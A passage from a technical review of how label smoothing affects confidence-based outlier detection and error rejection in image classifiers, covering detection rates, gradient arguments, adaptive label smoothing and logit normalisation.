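| CIFAR-10 → other CIFAR-10 classes | 54.7% | 54.9% | 41.1% | 53.6% |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 classes | 28.4% | 32.7% | 11.5% | 32.7% |
| TinyImageNet → other TinyImageNet classes | 77.6% | 77.3% | 75.7% | 77.1% |
| Average | 38.8% | 38.9% | 30.0% | 38.7% |

With hard labels, the maximum logit was a better detection score than the maximum softmax probability on all five datasets. Smoothing removed nearly all of that advantage. By this measure, smoothing did not on average worsen detection with the maximum softmax probability, and it improved detection on house numbers.

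However, FPR95 describes only one threshold, so it can fail to reflect damage at others. On the rice leaves, the maximum softmax probability put 7.6% of the inlier–outlier pairs in the wrong order with hard labels and 18.8% with smoothing. The least confident 5% of inliers appear in only 5% of the pairs, so at least 13.8 of the 18.8 percentage points must come from pairs containing other inliers. Smoothing therefore left many outliers with higher confidence than inliers that the detector would normally accept easily.

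### Why smaller values aren't enough

Xu and colleagues argue that smoothing harms detection because it narrows the range of the outputs. In their smoothed networks, the average maximum probability approached 1 − α and the maximum logits shrank, so inliers and outliers overlapped more.

But smoothing can lower AUROC only if it shrinks the logits unequally, just as a contraction has to be uneven to lower AUROC for a distance score. Suppose three inliers have maximum logits of 6, 10 and 14, and three outliers have 4, 7 and 8. The inlier has the higher logit in seven of the nine inlier-outlier pairs, so AUROC is 0.78. If smoothing reduces the inliers' logits to 4.5, 5 and 5.5 and the outliers' to 3, 4.8 and 5.2, the inlier has the higher logit in only six pairs, and AUROC falls to 0.67.

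In this example, the inliers' logits have, on the whole, shrunk by a larger factor than the outliers'. This is expected because smoothing gives all training examples the same finite logit gap as a target, which most limits the inliers with the largest gaps. Smoothing reduces the gap less for an outlier that never reached the target.

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, tracked the lengths of embeddings in a network trained with hard labels. Embeddings of known and new classes had similar lengths at the start of training. Both grew, but those of known classes grew much more, so those of new classes ended up shorter. Vaze and colleagues explain that a longer embedding lowers the loss on an example that the network classifies correctly, while a shorter one limits the loss on an uncertain example. The network seems to treat new classes like uncertain examples.

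The maximum logit uses this difference in length, which softmax partly removes. Smoothing should reduce the difference, because longer embeddings no longer lower the loss once the logit gaps reach their targets. That would explain why the maximum logit lost its advantage in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

Stronger contraction of inliers would also explain how smoothing can help a distance score and harm a confidence score in the same network. Inliers normally have smaller distances and larger logits than outliers. Shrinking both by a larger factor for inliers would move their distances further from those of outliers and their logits closer. This is an inference, since none of these studies measured both changes in the same networks.

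Another possible cause is that outliers land inside the compact clusters of the known classes. Xu and colleagues suspect this because smoothing made those classes more compact in their t-SNE plots but didn't improve detection. Such feature collapse would harm distance scores too, but t-SNE plots are weak evidence for it.

### Equal wrong classes without a confidence limit

Smoothing sets a limit on the correct class's probability and makes the wrong classes equally likely. Xu and colleagues blame the limit, so they designed *adaptive label smoothing* to keep only the equal wrong classes. Its loss for an example of class y is

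$$-\log p_y + \lambda\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i \neq m}(p_i - \bar p)^2}$$

where m is the class with the highest probability and $\bar p$ is the average probability of the others. The added term is the standard deviation of the non-maximal probabilities. In the main version, it applies only to examples that the network classifies correctly.

With ten classes, the penalty is zero when the top class has a probability of 0.91 and each wrong class has 0.01. It is also zero when the top class has 0.991 and each wrong class has 0.001, because the loss sets no target for the top class. If the top class has 0.91 and a single wrong class has the remaining 0.09, the standard deviation of the nine wrong-class probabilities is 0.028.

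At λ = 5, this method slightly improved the average AUROC on the five datasets over hard labels, from 0.871 to 0.874 for the maximum softmax probability and from 0.893 to 0.896 for the maximum logit. On the rice leaves, it reached 0.925 and 0.922, whereas ordinary smoothing had lowered the AUROC to 0.812 and 0.806. The classes still looked compact in the plots, so compactness alone doesn't seem to harm confidence scores.

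The comparison doesn't fully isolate the limit on confidence. The network can reduce the standard deviation by making the wrong classes' probabilities more equal or by making them all smaller, since halving each one halves the penalty. The new term therefore rewards higher confidence as well as equal probabilities across the wrong classes, and Xu and colleagues did observe larger maximum logits.

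### How smoothing changes the gradient

Xia and colleagues explain unequal suppression more precisely. They study *selective classification*, in which a classifier rejects inputs it is likely to get wrong, so their explanation concerns errors on known classes.

Let $\pi_k$ be the true probability that an image belongs to class k. A blurred photograph might be a husky with probability 0.7 and a malamute with probability 0.3. If $p_k$ is the network's probability for class k, the gradients of the expected loss with respect to the logit $z_k$ are

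$$\text{hard labels: } p_k - \pi_k$$

$$\text{smoothing: } p_k - (1-\alpha)\pi_k - \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives the gradient that smoothing adds:

$$\alpha\left(\pi_k - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

Training moves each logit against its gradient, so a positive value pushes the logit down. For the highest logit, $\pi_k$ is the probability that the network's prediction is correct. With ten classes and α = 0.1, smoothing therefore adds the following:

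| Probability that the prediction is correct | Gradient added to the maximum logit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.02 |
| 0 | −0.01 |

Smoothing suppresses the maximum logit most when the prediction is most likely to be correct. Suppose the network gives two images the same top probability, but the first prediction is certainly correct and the second has a 0.3 chance of being correct. Smoothing pushes down the first image's maximum logit 4.5 times as hard, which makes the network relatively more confident about the second prediction.

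Smoothing also affects the other logits. If the doubtful image has a 0.7 probability of belonging to one other class, smoothing adds a gradient of 0.06 to that class's logit and only 0.02 to the top logit. It therefore pushes the more likely class's logit down harder, which slightly favors the network's wrong prediction. The same effect underlies what Zhou and colleagues call error amplification.

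This argument depends on the network fitting some images badly. A network that fitted the smoothed targets perfectly would give each class the probability $(1-\alpha)\pi_k + \alpha/K$, which rises with $\pi_k$. Its most confident predictions would still be the most likely to be correct, so smoothing would do no harm. The gradient also applies only to training images. Late in training, a network may classify nearly all of these correctly, and with ordinary one-class labels, smoothing then adds the same gradient to the maximum logit for each correct example. The formula therefore predicts the direction of the harm, but not its size on new images.

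Xia and colleagues did find the expected pattern on new images. Among predictions with the same maximum softmax probability, errors had higher maximum logits than correct predictions in the smoothed networks, but similar maximum logits in the hard-label networks. This suggests that a user of a smoothed network should distrust a high maximum logit, which fits the especially large losses that Xu and colleagues found for that score. The comparison doesn't by itself show that softmax ranks errors badly, because it holds the softmax probability fixed.

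### More confident errors

Xia and colleagues measured the effect on rejection by sorting predictions by maximum softmax probability and computing the error rate among the most confident ones. Their ImageNet networks included a 50-layer network and a small vision transformer, and the runs for each design differed only in α. They have published their code and most important trained networks.

When the detector accepted every image, smoothing slightly lowered the error rate. As the detector rejected more images, the hard-label networks soon performed better. When errors were limited to 1% of accepted images, every smoothed version of the 50-layer network accepted almost none. Smoothing also harmed rejection in a network that labels each pixel of a street scene. In one scene, both the hard-label and the smoothed network mistook part of a pavement for road, but only the smoothed one was highly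 confident.

Xia and colleagues then tested images that the networks should fit less well. They mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes, and accepted the most confident 10% of the whole collection:

| Smoothing strength | 50 layers: errors on accepted photographs | 50 layers: sketches accepted | 50 layers: errors on accepted sketches | Transformer: sketches accepted | Transformer: errors on accepted sketches |
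|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 1,148 | 6.4% | 559 | 6.3% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 1,666 | 17.8% | 859 | 11.9% |
| 0.2 | 3.3% | 2,280 | 24.1% | 1,161 | 13.9% |
| 0.3 | 3.8% | 2,362 | 27.4% | 1,470 | 20.0% |

In the 50-layer network, smoothing at α = 0.1 nearly tripled the error rate on accepted sketches. The network accepted 518 more sketches and classified 296 of them correctly, but the number of accepted errors rose from 74 to 296. At α = 0.3, that number reached 647. The transformer showed a weaker version of the same pattern.

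The harm also appeared on CIFAR-100 and in small networks trained on film reviews and on tables of customer data. It was weaker on the tables, which Xia and colleagues think may be easier for a network to fit. That agrees with their explanation, though small test sets with few errors make these results less precise.

### From errors to outliers

The sketches come from a different distribution, so they are outliers in the broad sense used here, but they still belong to known classes and a classifier can label them correctly. An image of a new class has no correct label among those classes, so every confident prediction on it is a mistake.

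In Xia and colleagues' formula, the true probability of the predicted class is 0 for such an image, so smoothing doesn't suppress its maximum logit. Most inliers are correctly classified, so smoothing strongly suppresses their maximum logits. The contrast is even sharper in tests that count only correctly classified test images as inliers, as Hendrycks and Gimpel did when they tested the maximum softmax probability on outliers.

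The formula can't be applied directly to outliers, though, because training never computes a gradient on them. Smoothing can suppress an outlier's logits only through features that the outlier shares with the training data. If few of its features are shared, smoothing should change its logits less than an inlier's, as the formula suggests, but if nearly all are shared, smoothing should suppress both inputs' logits by similar amounts, and their order might not change.

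Detecting errors well and detecting outliers well can also require different scores. In Xia and colleagues' tests, energy, a popular score for detecting outliers, was much worse than the maximum softmax probability at finding errors, and smoothing made energy even worse. They leave the effect of smoothing on outlier detection to future work, but their published networks would allow a direct test.

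### Normalising the logits

Xia and colleagues found that *logit normalisation*, a method proposed by Cattelan and Silva, recovers much of the loss in rejecting errors. It needs no retraining. The method subtracts the average logit $\bar z$ from every logit, divides the results by their overall size, and uses the largest value as the confidence:

$$\frac{\max_k z_k - \bar z}{\left(\sum_k |z_k - \bar z|^m\right)^{1/m}}$$

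The user chooses the exponent m by testing a few values on validation images. With m = 2, the denominator is the ordinary length of the vector of centred logits. The following example has ten classes, and the logits of each image average zero:

| Image | Two highest logits | Each other logit | Maximum softmax probability | Normalised maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 and 3 | −1.125 | 0.947 | 0.81 |
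| B | 9 and 6 | −1.875 | 0.952 | 0.75 |

Softmax depends on differences between logits, and the two highest logits differ by 3 in both images, so the two images have almost the same top probability. Image B gets a lower score under normalisation, which depends on the ratios between logits, because its highest logit is only 1.5 times the second, compared with twice the second in image A.

In a smoothed network, errors tend to have higher maximum logits than correct predictions with the same softmax probability. The errors are therefore more like image B, and normalisation moves them down the ranking. Hard-label networks don't show this difference, which explains why normalisation barely helped them.

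To support the explanation, Xia and colleagues prove that adding the same positive number to a set of unequal positive logits lowers the normalised maximum. The proof doesn't describe the method exactly, because the method subtracts the average, which cancels any number added to every logit. In their networks, however, the highest logits varied much more than the rest. Raising only those logits has the effect shown in the example.

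With normalisation, the smoothed networks rejected errors almost as well as the hard-label ones and kept their slightly higher accuracy. But in one street scene, confidence stayed high across a large misclassified area even after normalisation.

Normalising the logits could make outliers harder to detect, because it ignores the logits' overall size. Suppose an outlier activates the same features as image A, but half as strongly, so its logits are all half as large. Its maximum softmax probability is only 0.69, compared with 0.947 for image A, but the normalised maximum is 0.81 for both. Normalisation would therefore discard the difference in strength that Vaze and colleagues found between known and unknown classes. A separate test is needed to determine whether it helps or harms outlier detection in smoothed networks.

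### Contrary evidence

Vaze and colleagues don't show that smoothing tends to harm outlier detection, although Xu and colleagues cite their study as evidence for this. Vaze and colleagues chose the smoothing strength that gave the best accuracy on held-out images of known classes, which was 0 on every standard dataset except TinyImageNet. Smoothing therefore didn't improve accuracy on the other datasets in their tests, but accuracy on known classes doesn't directly measure outlier detection.

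On TinyImageNet, however, they found that smoothing helped significantly at a strength of 0.9, far above the usual 0.1. The network learned 20 classes, and the outliers came from another 180. With the formula used here, a strength of 0.9 gives the correct class a target of 0.145 and each of the other 19 classes 0.045. In the step that apparently added smoothing, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 84.2% and the AUROC of the maximum logit rose from 0.784 to 0.830.

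Vaze and colleagues argue that better classifiers are generally better at detecting new classes. Across their small datasets, accuracy and AUROC correlated at 0.95. But better accuracy doesn't seem to explain all of the gain on TinyImageNet. For each percentage point of accuracy gained, AUROC rose by about 0.4 to 0.6 points in earlier improvements to the same network, such as longer training and stronger image augmentation, but by 2.7 points in the smoothing step.

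Xu and colleagues used the same network design and TinyImageNet task, but tried smoothing strengths only up to 0.3. In that range, smoothing lowered the FPR95 of the maximum softmax probability by up to one percentage point and raised that of the maximum logit by about one. Both studies could be right if very strong smoothing has a different effect on this dataset. Testing that would require measuring AUROC across the whole range of α.

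In Xu and colleagues' experiments, smoothing reduced GEN's detection performance about as much as energy's. GEN held up across the ImageNet training recipes that Krumpl and colleagues compared, but that isn't evidence that it can withstand smoothing alone.
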